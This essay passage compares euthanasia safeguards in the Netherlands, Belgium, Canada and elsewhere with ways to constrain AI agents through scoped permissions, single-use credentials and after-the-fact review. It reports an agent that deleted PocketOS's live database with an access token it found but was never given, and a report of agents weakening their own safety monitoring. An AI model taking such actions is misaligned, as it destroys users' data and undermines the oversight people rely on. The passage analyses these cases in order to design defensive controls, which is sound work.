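Hughes and the defenders of the acquittal also disagree about using evidence from outside the directive. Asscher and van de Vathorst welcome it because a directive must be clear enough to act on but not so narrow that it excludes cases the patient would have included. If conversations with the patient can help others interpret the directive, people can write one without hiring a lawyer.

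Hughes replies that anything a patient can explain to a doctor can also go into a better directive. Doctors may remember conversations wrongly, and relatives may have interests of their own. If courts uphold unclear directives, people have less reason to write clear ones. But he accepts that when the patient can no longer clarify an existing directive, considering the context may be better than ignoring it.

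Both sides are partly right, because they have different patients in mind. The woman in The Hague could not rewrite her clause in 2016, and ignoring what she had told her doctor would not have made it clearer. Someone who writes a directive today can still write the explanation down. The new family doctor in the other case could have asked her patient to do that, which would have left the committee less to reconstruct.

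Buijsen criticizes the Supreme Court's method. The law allows a directive to replace a spoken request when a patient is "no longer capable of expressing her will". He argues that, read literally, this describes only someone in a deep coma, and the woman in The Hague was still expressing wishes of some kind. The court relied on parliamentary debates from about twenty years earlier to conclude that the law also covers dementia. It did not mention the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to protect vulnerable people from decisions they do not make freely and with full understanding. Buijsen accepts that the court's interpretation may be the best one, but thinks the court failed to show this.

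### Why doctors seldom act on directives

In 2025 the RTE received 499 notifications of euthanasia for dementia. The patient still had capacity in 492 of them, so only seven (1.4%) relied on a directive. Buijsen counted 14 directive-based cases among the 947 dementia cases reported from 2012 to 2019, or 1.5%. The number of directive-based cases a year has risen, but only about as fast as euthanasia for dementia in general. If legal uncertainty had been the main obstacle, the share of cases relying on directives should have risen after the Supreme Court removed much of that uncertainty.

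Doctors themselves describe a different obstacle. Kouwenhoven and colleagues interviewed 51 doctors and 16 members of the public about a fictional patient, Mr. Smit, who could no longer recognize his family or discuss his treatment and whose doctor followed his directive. Almost all the doctors said the patient should confirm the request and the suffering when the decision is made. The researchers suggest that doctors become willing to end a life by talking with the patient and coming to understand the suffering. A directive can legally replace the request, but it cannot make a doctor willing in the same way.

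Some of the difficulty is practical. In an earlier survey that Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite, 54% of doctors specializing in care of the elderly agreed that nobody can determine whether a patient without capacity experiences dementia as unbearable, and 76% agreed that it is impossible to determine when to carry out a directive. Before the case in The Hague went to court, 220 doctors placed newspaper advertisements saying that they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it. Doctors are free to refuse any request for euthanasia.

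Asscher and van de Vathorst reported that the prosecution had made doctors more afraid. After prosecutors announced the case, Expertisecentrum Euthanasie received many more requests, including simpler ones. Hughes considers the increase weak evidence of deterrence, since doctors who are unsure of the law ought to seek advice. Fear may still have affected some doctors, but the reluctance that Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe predates the prosecution.

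Most doctors therefore advise patients with dementia to choose euthanasia at "five to twelve", while they still have capacity, DutchNews.nl reports. This avoids the problem of interpretation, but patients who follow the advice may give up months they would have enjoyed. A directive that doctors were willing to follow would let some of these patients live longer.

Belgium avoids most of the dispute by allowing doctors to act on an advance declaration only if the patient is irreversibly unconscious. Doctors rarely act on them. The Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia counted 19 cases based on advance declarations in 2023, nine in 2024 and six in 2025, when there were 4,486 cases of euthanasia in total. The commission does not explain the fall, and the numbers are so small that chance could account for part of it. According to *Euthanasia in Dementia*, proposals to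 extend the Belgian law to advanced dementia have failed so far.

### Canada's waiver and Quebec's advance requests

Since March 2021, Canada has let patients whose death is reasonably foreseeable sign a waiver of final consent, which gives up only the last confirmation. *Health care providers' ethical perspectives on waiver of final consent* (Variath, Peter and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions. Assessors must already have found the patient eligible, and the patient must know that they may lose capacity. The patient and the clinician who will give the drugs then agree in writing on a date. If the patient loses capacity before that date, the clinician can go ahead, unless the patient resists.

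This leaves the clinician much less to interpret than a Dutch directive does, because the patient already qualifies, has chosen the date and has usually spoken to the clinician recently. But resistance remains difficult to judge. Under Canada's Criminal Code, involuntary words, sounds or gestures in response to contact do not count as resistance. A clinician whose patient sat up, as the woman in The Hague did, would still have to decide within seconds whether the movement was involuntary.

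Variath and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians shortly before the waiver became law. Most supported it because they expected it to spare patients suffering, but they said they would decide case by case whether to sign an agreement. That would depend partly on how well they knew the patient and how far away the date was. They expected to hesitate if they could not tell whether the patient was suffering or if the family objected. These were predictions, so they do not show what clinicians have done since.

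Since 30 October 2024, Quebec has let people with a diagnosed, incurable illness that will take away their capacity request an assisted death in advance, even if they do not yet qualify for one. A professional helps them describe the symptoms that should lead to the assisted death. Clinicians must later confirm that the patient has those symptoms and appears to be suffering unbearably, and they must respect a refusal. Canada's criminal law has no exception for such requests, so Quebec's prosecution service told its prosecutors not to charge clinicians who follow the provincial rules. Many people who have signed a request will keep their capacity for years, so it is too early to tell whether Quebec's clinicians will be more willing than Dutch doctors to act on one.

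### Writing a standing permission for an agent

Instructions given in advance are far more common in software. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again", and 49.5% had written rules allowing commands in advance. These figures count users, so they do not show how many of the permissions led to harm. A user who chooses "don't ask again" for a command that lists files gives up very little oversight.

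The Dutch figures are low partly because a person has to act on each directive, and that person can refuse. A harness applies a rule whenever the rule's conditions are met, however odd the circumstances. An agent may also interpret an instruction as covering something its author never considered. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. The limits therefore have to be written into both the permission itself and the software that enforces it.

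Suppose the design studio builds test sites for its clients and tells the hosting company's agent, "Delete test sites when the project is finished." A project might be finished when the studio delivers the design, when the client approves it or when the client pays. Some clients may also have started using their test site for real customers. The studio could write this instead:

*Until 31 March, the agent may delete sites it created for us as test sites, with their backups, if we have marked the project as closed and nobody has visited or changed the site for 30 days. It may delete at most five a week.*

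This version is probably too narrow, and the agent will sometimes have to take a minute to ask about a site that the studio would happily have deleted. In dementia, a directive that is too narrow can leave someone suffering for years, which is the best argument for interpreting directives generously, as the Supreme Court does. That argument is weak for deletions, so the review committee's restrictive reading is the better model. The agent may use context as a reason to ask, but never to extend a permission beyond its words. For example, a complaint last week from the studio's manager about paying for old sites does not authorize the agent to delete a sixth.

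The company can also help customers draft permissions, as Hughes wants done for patients. Unlike a patient's directive, a permission can be tested on past events. Before accepting one, the harness could list everything it would have allowed in the past six months. If the original sentence would have allowed the agent to delete 31 sites, including three with visitors the week before, the studio would see the problem at once.

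### Expiry and a fresh check

Permissions go out of date as circumstances change. Suppose the hosting company's customers have 200 standing permissions, each with a 2% chance per month of going out of date, and customers correct any outdated permission when they renew it. The chance that a permission is out of date *n* months after renewal is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Permission lasts | Chance it is out of date at the end | Average number out of date, of 200 | Renewals per year |
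|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 2 | 2,400 |
| 3 months | 6% | 6 | 800 |
| 12 months | 22% | 22 | 200 |
| 24 months | 38% | 42 | 100 |

Shortening the term from a year to three months removes about 16 outdated permissions and adds 600 renewals a year. Shortening it further to one month removes only four more permissions and adds another 1,600 renewals. The benefit of such short terms may disappear if approval fatigue leads customers to renew without reading. The company can send fewer renewal requests by letting unused permissions lapse without asking the customer.

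Expiry dates on advance instructions work better for agents than for patients. Belgian advance declarations lapsed after five years until a 2020 law made new ones valid indefinitely. A patient who forgets to renew may be unconscious, and so unable to renew, by the time anyone notices. An agent can simply ask the studio to renew an instruction that has lapsed.

Even a three-month permission can go out of date on its second day, so the harness should also check the circumstances before every irreversible action. Dutch doctors have to establish that the patient is in the state the directive describes and is actually suffering. The harness can similarly confirm that the site meets the written conditions, then check for signs that the reason for the permission no longer holds. The studio wanted to delete sites that nobody needed. If a client has just paid to renew a site's web address, somebody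 probably needs the site, even though the written conditions don't cover web addresses. In that case, the harness should hold the deletion and ask the studio.

### When the user can still be asked

According to the ministers' letter, a Dutch advance directive takes effect only when a doctor is convinced that the patient can no longer form and express a relevant will. Until then, the directive can at most support or clarify what the patient says now. An agent's user, by contrast, is usually away only for a few hours and can answer when they return. For an irreversible action, the agent should therefore treat an old permission as evidence of what the user wants, and ask if there is any doubt.

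A present objection should always stop the action. The Supreme Court had reason to discount some objections because advanced dementia can make it impossible to know what a patient means. That reason does not apply to a studio manager who writes "wait, not that one". The manager may be mistaken, but the agent can find out by waiting for an explanation. An objection from the client who owns the site should also stop the deletion, at least until an employee has looked into it. The agent must not be able to prevent objections, for example by muting the studio's notifications before it starts. The Supreme Court accepted sedation for a patient who might become distressed without understanding why, but nothing comparable justifies keeping a user from noticing what an agent is doing.

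Sometimes nobody can answer the agent in time, as when the studio wants its old sites deleted overnight. Canada's waiver is a better model for this than a general directive. Before going home, the manager could approve a list of four named sites for deletion at two in the morning, provided nobody visits or changes them before then. The agent would need no further confirmation, but it could not choose which sites to delete or when. If someone changed one of the sites at midnight, the agent would leave that site in place until the manager returned.

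The comparison with advance directives fails when the person who gave a permission leaves. A directive takes effect when the patient loses capacity, but an agent's standing permission should end when the person who gave it loses authority over the account. If the studio's manager resigns, the harness should suspend each permission that manager gave until a successor has read and reapproved it.

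## Controlling how the approved action is carried out

A doctor can be justified in performing euthanasia and still do it badly. In five of the seven cases that the RTE faulted in 2025, the patient met all the conditions, but the doctors breached the rules in how they carried out the euthanasia.

That share exaggerates how often execution goes wrong compared with the earlier steps. The committees can fault execution more easily than a doctor's judgment of suffering, because they can check execution against a detailed professional guideline. Five cases in a year is also very few, although the committees may miss some because they rely on doctors' reports of their own procedures.

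### Three injections that missed the vein

In most Dutch cases the doctor injects two drugs through a line in a blood vessel. The first puts the patient in a coma, and the second relaxes the muscles, which stops the patient's breathing. Before giving the second drug, the doctor must check that the coma is deep enough by confirming that a protective reflex such as blinking is absent or by applying a painful stimulus. A patient who was still conscious when the second drug took effect would feel suffocated and be unable to move or call out.

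When a drug doesn't work as expected, the needle has usually slipped out of the vessel without anyone noticing. The coma drug then collects under the skin and reaches the brain slowly. Hilda Tjeerdsma, a doctor on one of the committees, explains in the RTE's report that the patient may still fall asleep, so the drug seems to have worked, but the coma is shallower and shorter.

One woman in her seventies did not die after the second drug. Her doctor realized the line had failed and put in a new one. He knew he should start over with the coma drug, but he gave only the second drug because he was afraid the small needle would fail again and wanted to finish for the sake of the woman and her family. He assumed she was still in a coma because she hadn't reacted to the new needle, but the committees don't accept that as a check.

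In another case, nurses had placed the line the day before, and a bandage covered it. The doctor did not suspect a problem with the line because the injections had met no resistance. The woman's heart kept beating, so about 40 minutes later he gave her more of the coma drug through the same line. A nurse then looked under the bandage and found a large swelling. An hour after the first dose of the coma drug, the doctor injected the second drug directly into a blood vessel without a proper check.

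The third doctor noticed the problem early, when his patient, a woman in her eighties, said her arm hurt. But she seemed to be falling asleep, so he waited for the coma drug to work. After 10 to 15 minutes he checked her properly and found that she no longer responded to pain. He then spent about ten minutes getting a new line in, and he gave the second drug without repeating the check or giving the coma drug again.

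Nobody knows whether any of these women felt the second drug. The committees found breaches because the doctors had not done enough to rule it out.

### The 30-minute rule

The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees had struggled with such cases before. Their *Annual Report* for 2023 says they put several notifications on hold for months because they risked judging them inconsistently.

Since 1 July 2025 they have applied a fixed limit. They find a breach if 30 minutes or more pass between the coma drug and the last dose of the second drug, unless the doctor has meanwhile given a new dose of the coma drug through a new, working line. The reason is that a coma check is no longer reliable enough after that long. Staying under 30 minutes does not guarantee approval. The third doctor took about 20 to 25 minutes, and the committee still found a breach.

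The committees advise doctors to begin again when something goes wrong. The doctor puts in a new line, gives the full dose of the coma drug even if the patient already seems to be in a coma, and checks the coma before giving the second drug. Doctors therefore need to bring a second set of drugs to every euthanasia. In late 2025 the medical guideline added that doctors should also begin again if the patient is not in a deep enough coma within ten minutes of the first drug, or is still breathing ten minutes after the second.

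Tjeerdsma says that even experienced doctors can run into these problems and may depart from the guideline in the heat of the moment. A trigger set in advance leaves the doctor less to decide at the bedside. It might not have helped the first woman, though, because her doctor knew what he was supposed to do and chose not to do it.

### Two doctors who let a trainee inject

The other two breaches concerned who gave the drugs. A married couple wanted to die at the same moment, and their family doctor could not treat both at once. Two days beforehand, he asked a trainee in his practice to give the drugs to the wife. The trainee had never met her but had read the reports on her case. The trainee injected both drugs on the doctor's instructions, and the two of them checked the wife's coma together.

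The committee held that one doctor must give a patient all the drugs, so that it can review that doctor's conduct. It also noted that the trainee depended on the doctor and might not have felt free to refuse.

In the second case, a psychiatrist gave a man in his sixties a lethal drink. They had agreed that she would switch to an injection if he was still alive after two hours. When that time came, she checked his coma properly but skipped the coma-inducing drug that the guideline requires at this point. A trainee then injected the muscle relaxant. The committee accepted the omission because the psychiatrist's check had ensured that the man would not feel the injection. It did not accept the trainee's part, even though the psychiatrist had supervised it.

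This strictness seems reasonable even though the trainees apparently harmed neither patient, because whoever injects the drugs is the last person who can stop the procedure. A trainee who has never met the patient is less likely to notice a change of mind, and one whose training depends on the supervising doctor may find it harder to act on it.

### When the drug stays at home

A Dutch doctor must also keep the drugs out of other people's hands until the euthanasia. In a 2023 case, a man in his forties with kidney cancer asked to wait until later that day so that a relative could say goodbye. The doctor, who had already put in the IV line, went back to his practice and left the drugs with the family in a sealed box. Nothing happened to the drugs, but the committee found a breach because the patient or someone else could have used them. The doctor agreed in hindsight that trusting the family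 was not a good enough reason to leave the drugs with them.

Oregon deliberately lets patients keep the drug. According to the Oregon Health Authority, 5,520 people have received a prescription since 1997, and 3,691 of them (67%) have died from taking the drug. The other third includes people who died of their illness, people who are still alive and people whose fate the state doesn't know.

Of the 400 people who died from the drug in 2025, 42 used a prescription from an earlier year. One had first asked for assisted dying almost seven years before. Among patients for whom the state knows who was present, 21% took the drug without a health professional or volunteer there. The state doesn't know whether complications occurred in 280 of the 400 cases, so a failure as serious as those in the three Dutch cases might have gone unrecorded.

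In Queensland, Australia, an assisted-dying drug left at a patient's home killed someone else. Kennedys' *Improving safeguards against misuse of voluntary assisted dying substances by non-eligible patients* (2024), a law firm's summary of the inquest, describes what happened. The state's assisted-dying service delivered the drug to the terminally ill patient on 24 April 2023. The patient's spouse, a man in his eighties according to AAP's *'Tragic flaws' in Qld assisted dying law, coroner finds*, was responsible for returning any that was left over. The couple caught COVID-19 and went into hospital. The patient could no longer swallow and chose to have clinicians give the drug there. The clinicians used a second supply, and nobody collected the first.

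The patient died on 8 May, and the widower had until 10 May to return the unused drug. The service phoned him on 8 and 12 May but didn't reach him. On 16 May his adult child told the service that they hoped to return the drug the next day. The widower took the drug and died on 16 May.

He had a history of depression, but the law did not require anyone to ask about it. The coroner found that the service's staff had broken no rules and blamed the rules instead. QLS Proctor's *Death exposes flaws in VAD processes* (2024) reports that the coroner asked why such a dangerous drug should leave a health professional's control before the patient is ready to take it. He proposed delivering it at seven days' notice, with a professional present while the patient takes it. He was also unimpressed by the service's new "real-time monitoring", a daily count of the kits in people's homes that did not show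 where each kit was or whether someone had used it.

### The case for letting patients keep it

*Should self‐administered voluntary assisted dying be supervised?*, a 2025 article on the inquest, replies that this is the only recorded case of its kind in Australia, compared with 1,258 deaths since 2019 in which patients took the drug themselves. Even more eligible people received the drug and never took it. If a clinician had to be present, some patients in remote areas would die or lose capacity before one was available. A patient who has the drug at home can choose when to take it, postpone taking it or decide against it without having to explain.

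A prescription may benefit a patient who never uses it. *Clinical Criteria for Physician Aid in Dying*, published in 2016, argues that merely receiving one improves patients' lives by giving them a sense of control.

This comfort may not depend on having the drug in the house. Only a minority of the people whom the Swiss organization Dignitas approves go on to use its help, and *Cross-sectional research into counselling for non-physician assisted suicide* suggests that they regard the option as an "emergency exit". Yet Dignitas does not send them home with a drug. A drug that a nurse would bring on request might be nearly as reassuring, provided the nurse came quickly, because seven days is too long for someone who may lose capacity tomorrow.

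The Queensland death better supports a narrower rule that still lets patients keep the drug at home. The service now requires patients to return the first supply before clinicians give them the second, and this has been law since July 2024. If staff had followed that rule in 2023, the drug would have been out of the house before the patient died.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An AI agent needs access to a database to delete it, and programs often get access through a token, a string of characters that works like a password. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's live database using a token it had not been given for the job.

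PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

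*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) adds that the volume had the same name in the test and live environments. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, as Anthropic found when it re-examined the hacking incidents, but Crane and Railway agree on what the agent did.

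Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed and that the process for creating a token didn't make the difference obvious. Either way, PocketOS had stored a token without knowing what it could do.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect their rentals and the rental companies had no record of the bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed later bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but not one made by a program that sent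 the command directly. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour undo period for both kinds of deletion.

Nobody had approved this deletion. The agent did not have to ask before making it, so a stricter approval question would not have prevented it. Crane's explicit safety rules did not stop the agent either, but a token that could only manage web addresses would have made the deletion impossible.

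### Credentials that work once

The drug in Queensland and the token at PocketOS were each supplied for one purpose and left where they could be used for another. A hosting company can avoid this more easily than a pharmacy, because it can issue a credential that expires after a single action and can cancel one without knowing where every copy is. The best argument for leaving the drug with the patient is that having it in reserve is a comfort, which an agent doesn't need.

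Suppose the design studio confirms that it meant its other shop, account 5206. An employee approves the deletion, and the seven-day hold passes without objections. The harness then takes over from the agent:

1. It retrieves the exact command that the employee approved, which is to delete account 5206 and its backups. The agent can't change the command or pass it to another agent.
2. It confirms that the approval is still valid. The company might let approvals expire 24 hours after the hold ends.
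3. It locks the account against changes and compares it with the record that the employee saw. If anything relevant is different, it stops and asks again.
4. It obtains a credential that can delete only account 5206 and expires after five minutes. The agent never sees this credential.
5. It runs the command, then checks the database to confirm that account 5206 is gone and the studio's other shop is still there.

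The third step has to come immediately before the deletion. The doctor who spent ten minutes on a new line had checked the coma properly, but too early. Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". During the hold the shop is offline and can't take orders, but its owner may still log in, pay a bill or renew the web address. If 1% of accounts show such activity each day, the effect on the 384 deletions approved each month for accounts in use is roughly as follows.

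| Time between last check and deletion | Accounts that change unnoticed each month |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 26 |
| 1 day | 4 |
| 1 hour | 0.2 |
| 1 minute | 0.003 |

The lock removes even the last of these. Most of the 26 changes will be harmless, such as a customer downloading old photos before leaving. At five minutes each, an employee can check all 26 in a little over two hours a month.

The final check must examine the result directly. The doctor concluded that his line was working because he felt no resistance, and treating the absence of an error message as success in a harness is the same kind of mistake.

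### When a step fails

The storage server might stop responding halfway through the deletion, with the shop gone and the backups still in place. An agent left to itself may look for another way to finish, as the one at PocketOS did when its login failed. The harness should cancel the credential, leave the remaining data alone and tell an employee which steps are complete. Any further attempt needs a new approval.

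This is stricter than the Dutch rule, under which a doctor whose first attempt fails tries again immediately, without consulting a colleague, because the patient can't be left between life and death. The stricter rule is acceptable here because the remaining backups can wait until Monday.

Repeating a step can also do harm. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, the money may still have arrived, in which case a second attempt would pay twice. The harness must check what has already happened before retrying. Many payment services also let the sender attach a unique reference to a payment so that the service can recognize and ignore a duplicate.

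Some jobs can't safely stop in the middle. If the hosting company is moving customers' mailboxes to a new server and the move fails, new emails may get lost until someone acts. The employee should therefore approve a way to reverse the move along with the plan, and the company should test it beforehand. The harness can then return the mailboxes to the old server if the move hasn't finished within, say, ten minutes. This works like the doctor's second set of drugs and fixed trigger, except that software can enforce the trigger even when the person in charge would rather continue.

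These controls let the harness obtain a credential for any account, so an intruder who takes over the harness could delete every account. The company can reduce this risk by having a separate system issue the credentials, refuse any request without a matching approval, and limit how many it grants per hour. The company must also cancel old tokens with broad permissions that employees have left in files, because an agent that finds one can bypass all of these controls.

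## Reviewing actions after they are done

The Dutch committees (RTE) can't help the patient whose file they are reading, but they can influence how doctors treat later patients. Similarly, a company that reviews its agent's irreversible actions after they have run can't undo them, but it can influence what the agent does later.

### From report to judgment

Each of the five regions has at least three lawyers, three ethicists and three doctors, enough for three committees, each with a lawyer as chair. According to the RTE, the ministers of health and justice appoint members to four-year terms, renewable once, but may not influence their judgments.

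The secretaries who first sort the reports are lawyers too. They consider roughly 95% of files routine, and for these the committee normally sends the doctor only a short letter without detailed reasons. Some cases never count as routine, however well documented, including those of minors, patients with a psychiatric disorder and patients with advanced dementia, and all cases from traveling doctors who don't belong to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie. A committee discusses these cases at a meeting and usually writes out its reasoning.

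The secretary's sorting is only advice, and members can move a file to the other group. They did so 65 times in 2025, or about once in every 150 files that the secretaries had considered routine. The low rate may mean that the secretaries sort very accurately, or that members with hundreds of files to read tend to trust the label. After an evaluation of the law in 2023, the RTE made its sorting criteria more open, so outsiders can at least judge the rules.

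A committee with doubts can ask the doctor for more information. In 2025 committees requested a written explanation in 18 cases and invited the doctor to a meeting in 23, including all seven in which they found a breach. Before finding a breach, a committee must share its draft and the file with the members and secretaries of every region in an online forum. This protects doctors from an unusually harsh committee. A routine approval normally needs only three people to agree, so the procedure guards better against wrongful findings of a breach than against wrongful approvals.

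The committee can't punish anyone. After a breach, the prosecutor and the health inspectorate decide whether to bring criminal or disciplinary proceedings. Under the prosecutors' guidelines, a suspected breach of the criteria on the request or the suffering should normally lead to prosecution, while other breaches usually don't. In practice prosecution is very rare, and the dementia case from The Hague was an exception.

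### Two months without meetings

Committees have six weeks to judge a case and can extend the deadline once by another six. In 2024 the secretariat was short of staff and fell behind. It recruited eight people, and in 2025 the RTE canceled all committee meetings for two months so that the secretaries could concentrate on sorting. The RTE also stopped publishing judgments for a time and paused its work on questions of interpretation for almost a year.

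The committees took an average of 42 days to judge a case in the first half of 2025 and 32 in the second, or 37 over the whole year. They received 10,341 cases and judged over 900 more than that, or about 11,250. If the 54 members shared the work evenly, each judged about 625 cases.

Giving priority to sorting helped the most doctors, some of whom sleep badly until the letter arrives. But the committees decide difficult cases at their meetings, and other doctors learn from the published judgments. The RTE temporarily gave up this work, which is the most likely to change how doctors treat future patients, to send out routine approvals faster. A company with a backlog of agent logs will be tempted to do the same, because closing 500 easy files looks more productive than spending a week on one strange deletion.

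### Three explanations for a low fault rate

The Dutch health minister's letter to parliament (Hermans, 2026, *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*) notes that two of the seven cases with a breach dated from 2024, so the seven should be compared with all the cases judged in 2025, which gives about one breach in 1,600. The RTE's *Annual report 2022* counted 13 breaches, or 0.15% of that year's notifications, and concluded "without any doubt" that Dutch doctors carry out euthanasia with great care.

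Committees might find a low rate of breaches because doctors follow good practice, because doctors avoid doubtful cases knowing that a committee will read the file, or because the committees are lenient.

Good practice probably explains most of this in routine cases. More than half of the patients in 2025 had cancer, and a consultant had almost always visited them. Consultants give a negative opinion in about one in ten consultations, which stops or postpones some weak cases before there is anything to report.

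The evidence for deterrence is thinner. Doctors have a legal reason to take the review seriously. *The legal relevance of a minor patient's wish to die* explains that failing to report a case is a crime even if the doctor met every criterion. But in a 2022 survey of 131 doctors who had reported a case, none said the procedure had felt incriminating, and only 15% called it a burden. One family doctor who forgot to answer a question on the form was alarmed by the committee's letter and never forgot that question again. Review evidently makes some doctors more careful with the form, but it is much harder to establish whether it changes how carefully they treat patients.

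In *Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide not meeting due care criteria in the Netherlands* (2017), David Gibbes Miller and Scott Kim examined whether the committees were lenient. They analyzed 32 of the 33 cases from 2012 to 2016 in which committees had found a breach. In 22, the doctor had broken only procedural rules, on consultation or on giving the drugs. The other ten involved the substantive criteria, most often the requirement that no reasonable alternative exists. Even in those ten, the committees focused mainly on whether the doctor had worked thoroughly and professionally, and less on whether the patient should have received euthanasia.

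Miller and Kim's description still largely fits later figures, although they look different at first. From 2017 to 2022 the committees found breaches in 44 of 42,396 cases. Of these 44, 14 concerned the patient's suffering and ten concerned the request, but in six of those ten the doctor was faulted for not asking an independent expert about the capacity of a patient with a psychiatric disorder.

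The questions that committees ask support the same conclusion. *Reporting of euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in the Netherlands* (Buiting, van Delden and colleagues, 2009) studied 158 approved files from 2005. In 35% of them, the doctor had written that there were other ways to relieve the patient's suffering, which most of the patients had refused. A patient may have good reasons to refuse treatment, and the refusal may settle the matter, but the committees rarely asked about it. In the 75 files about which a committee had requested more information, it asked about the consultation in 41%, about the suffering in 32%, and about alternatives in only one file.

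The committees are strict about what they can check in a file, and have found a breach because a supervised trainee gave the injection. On suffering, the law limits them to asking whether the doctor could reasonably have been convinced. The low fault rate is therefore good evidence that most doctors follow the procedure, but much weaker evidence that every patient qualified.

One comparison suggests that committees find more breaches when they read files more closely. Two of the seven breaches in 2025 concerned patients with psychiatric disorders, who accounted for 174 of the year's notifications, a breach rate of roughly 1% compared with about 0.05% for all other patients. Doctors may make more mistakes in psychiatric cases, but committees also discuss every psychiatric case at a meeting. If the extra attention explains even part of the gap, some routine files contain breaches that nobody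 has noticed. Two cases are too few to settle this, and one of the two breaches had nothing to do with psychiatry. The RTE could learn more by giving the same routine files to two committees, or by adding invented files with known faults.

### Cases that never reach a committee

These reviews depend on what doctors write. In all 158 files that Buiting and colleagues studied, the doctor reported no sign that anyone had pressured the patient. Like the Australian record on coercion, these reports can't show that there was no pressure. One Dutch elderly-care specialist said that if he doesn't write something down, it doesn't exist. He considered the consultant's visit more important than the committee's judgment.

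Sometimes a doctor does not report a case at all. To estimate how often this happens, Dutch researchers have sent a questionnaire about every five years since 1990 to the doctors of a sample of people who died. *End-of-life care often involves pain or symptom management*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, presents the 2021 results. The researchers count a death as euthanasia or assisted suicide, whatever the doctor calls it, if the doctor says that a drug caused it, that the purpose was to hasten death, and that the patient had asked for this. They divide the number of reported cases by the estimated total to get the reporting rate.

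| Year | Estimated cases | Reported cases | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2,700 | 486 | 18% |
| 2001 | 3,800 | 2,054 | 54% |
| 2005 | 2,425 | 1,933 | 80% |
| 2015 | 6,800 | 5,516 | 81% |
| 2021 | 9,275 | 7,666 | 83% |

Because the estimates come from samples, the true rate for 2021 could be anywhere from 72% to 94%.

Doctors reported slightly fewer cases in 2005 than in 2001. The reporting rate still jumped because the estimated total number of cases fell by more than a third, so the jump alone doesn't show that the law that took effect in 2002 succeeded. Some doctors may have switched to deep sedation, or begun to describe the same treatment differently.

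Doctors' reasons for not reporting have changed. In older research cited in *Physician-assisted suicide*, 92% of the family doctors who had not reported a case wanted to avoid a judicial inquiry. In the 2021 survey, doctors did not report 22 of the sampled cases. In 20 of these, the doctor did not think they had ended a life, and in one, the doctor admitted the case had not met the criteria. These doctors had typically given morphine or a sedative to someone with less than a week to live, and called it symptom relief. When doctors used the standard euthanasia drugs, they reported 99% of cases.

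Belgium shows the same pattern. *Assisted death in eating disorders*, a review of cases, summarizes a study by Tinne Smets and colleagues that used 2007 death certificates from Flanders. Doctors had reported only about half of the euthanasia cases. In 92% of unreported cases, the doctor did not regard the act as euthanasia. Doctors had failed to meet a legal requirement in 88% of unreported cases, compared with 18% of reported ones. The reporting rate may have changed since 2007.

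So there is little sign that Dutch doctors often perform standard euthanasia and hide it, although a doctor who hides a case from a committee might also hide it from a survey. The more common problem is that a doctor doesn't think of an act as euthanasia, and so doesn't call a consultant or report the case to the committee. The doctor may be right in some of these cases, since doctors can overestimate how much morphine shortens a life, but the doctor still decides whether anyone else checks that judgment.

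### A reviewer who judged his own case

In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered the euthanasia of a woman who had suffered from depression for about 40 years. Her son learned of it the next day. The doctor who performed it co-chaired the federal commission that reviews Belgian euthanasia cases, and the commission approved this one.

Belgian doctors report each euthanasia in two parts, and the commission normally reads only the part without names, to protect privacy and prevent favoritism. A member who recognized his own case would reveal himself by withdrawing, so the practice was for him to stay silent. The court held that leaving this to the member's discretion did not make the review independent. It found a violation of the right to life for this reason and because the criminal investigation had taken too long. It found no violation in the law's requirements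 for euthanasia or in how the doctors had applied them in this case.

New Zealand's review committee has a different weakness. Doctors send it a report after each assisted death, and it decides whether the report contains what the law requires, including the method, the people present and any problems with the drug. The committee can learn from such a report that an injection was botched, but not that the patient had misunderstood the prognosis or was afraid of a relative. Former members have complained publicly that they received too little information to recognize a wrongful death.

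The Ministry of Health's *Review of the End of Life Choice Act 2019* (2024) nevertheless expresses confidence that everyone who had received an assisted death in New Zealand, more than 970 people by then, was eligible and had chosen it. Another official, the registrar, checks the doctors' forms before releasing the prescription, and the ministry calls this a valuable safeguard. The check is a reason for some confidence, but it happens before the death, and the registrar also relies on what doctors write.

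### What later patients gain

Reviewing cases can lead to standards that are not written in any law. The Dutch 30-minute rule came from a series of failed procedures, each of which alone might have looked like bad luck. The RTE can now revise its code every January and July. It publishes every judgment on patients with advanced dementia who had lost capacity and on young patients with psychiatric disorders. Doctors found the published judgments hard to read, so the judgments have come with summaries since 2025.

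Reviewers who see all the files can also find patterns. A consultant who doesn't speak to the patient alone in one case may have had a good reason. When the committees saw this happen regularly, they raised it with the SCEN program, which put it in its newsletter, and they discussed it in talks to trainee consultants. The committees also discuss every case from unaffiliated traveling doctors, because they have little experience with this group and want to see how these doctors work.

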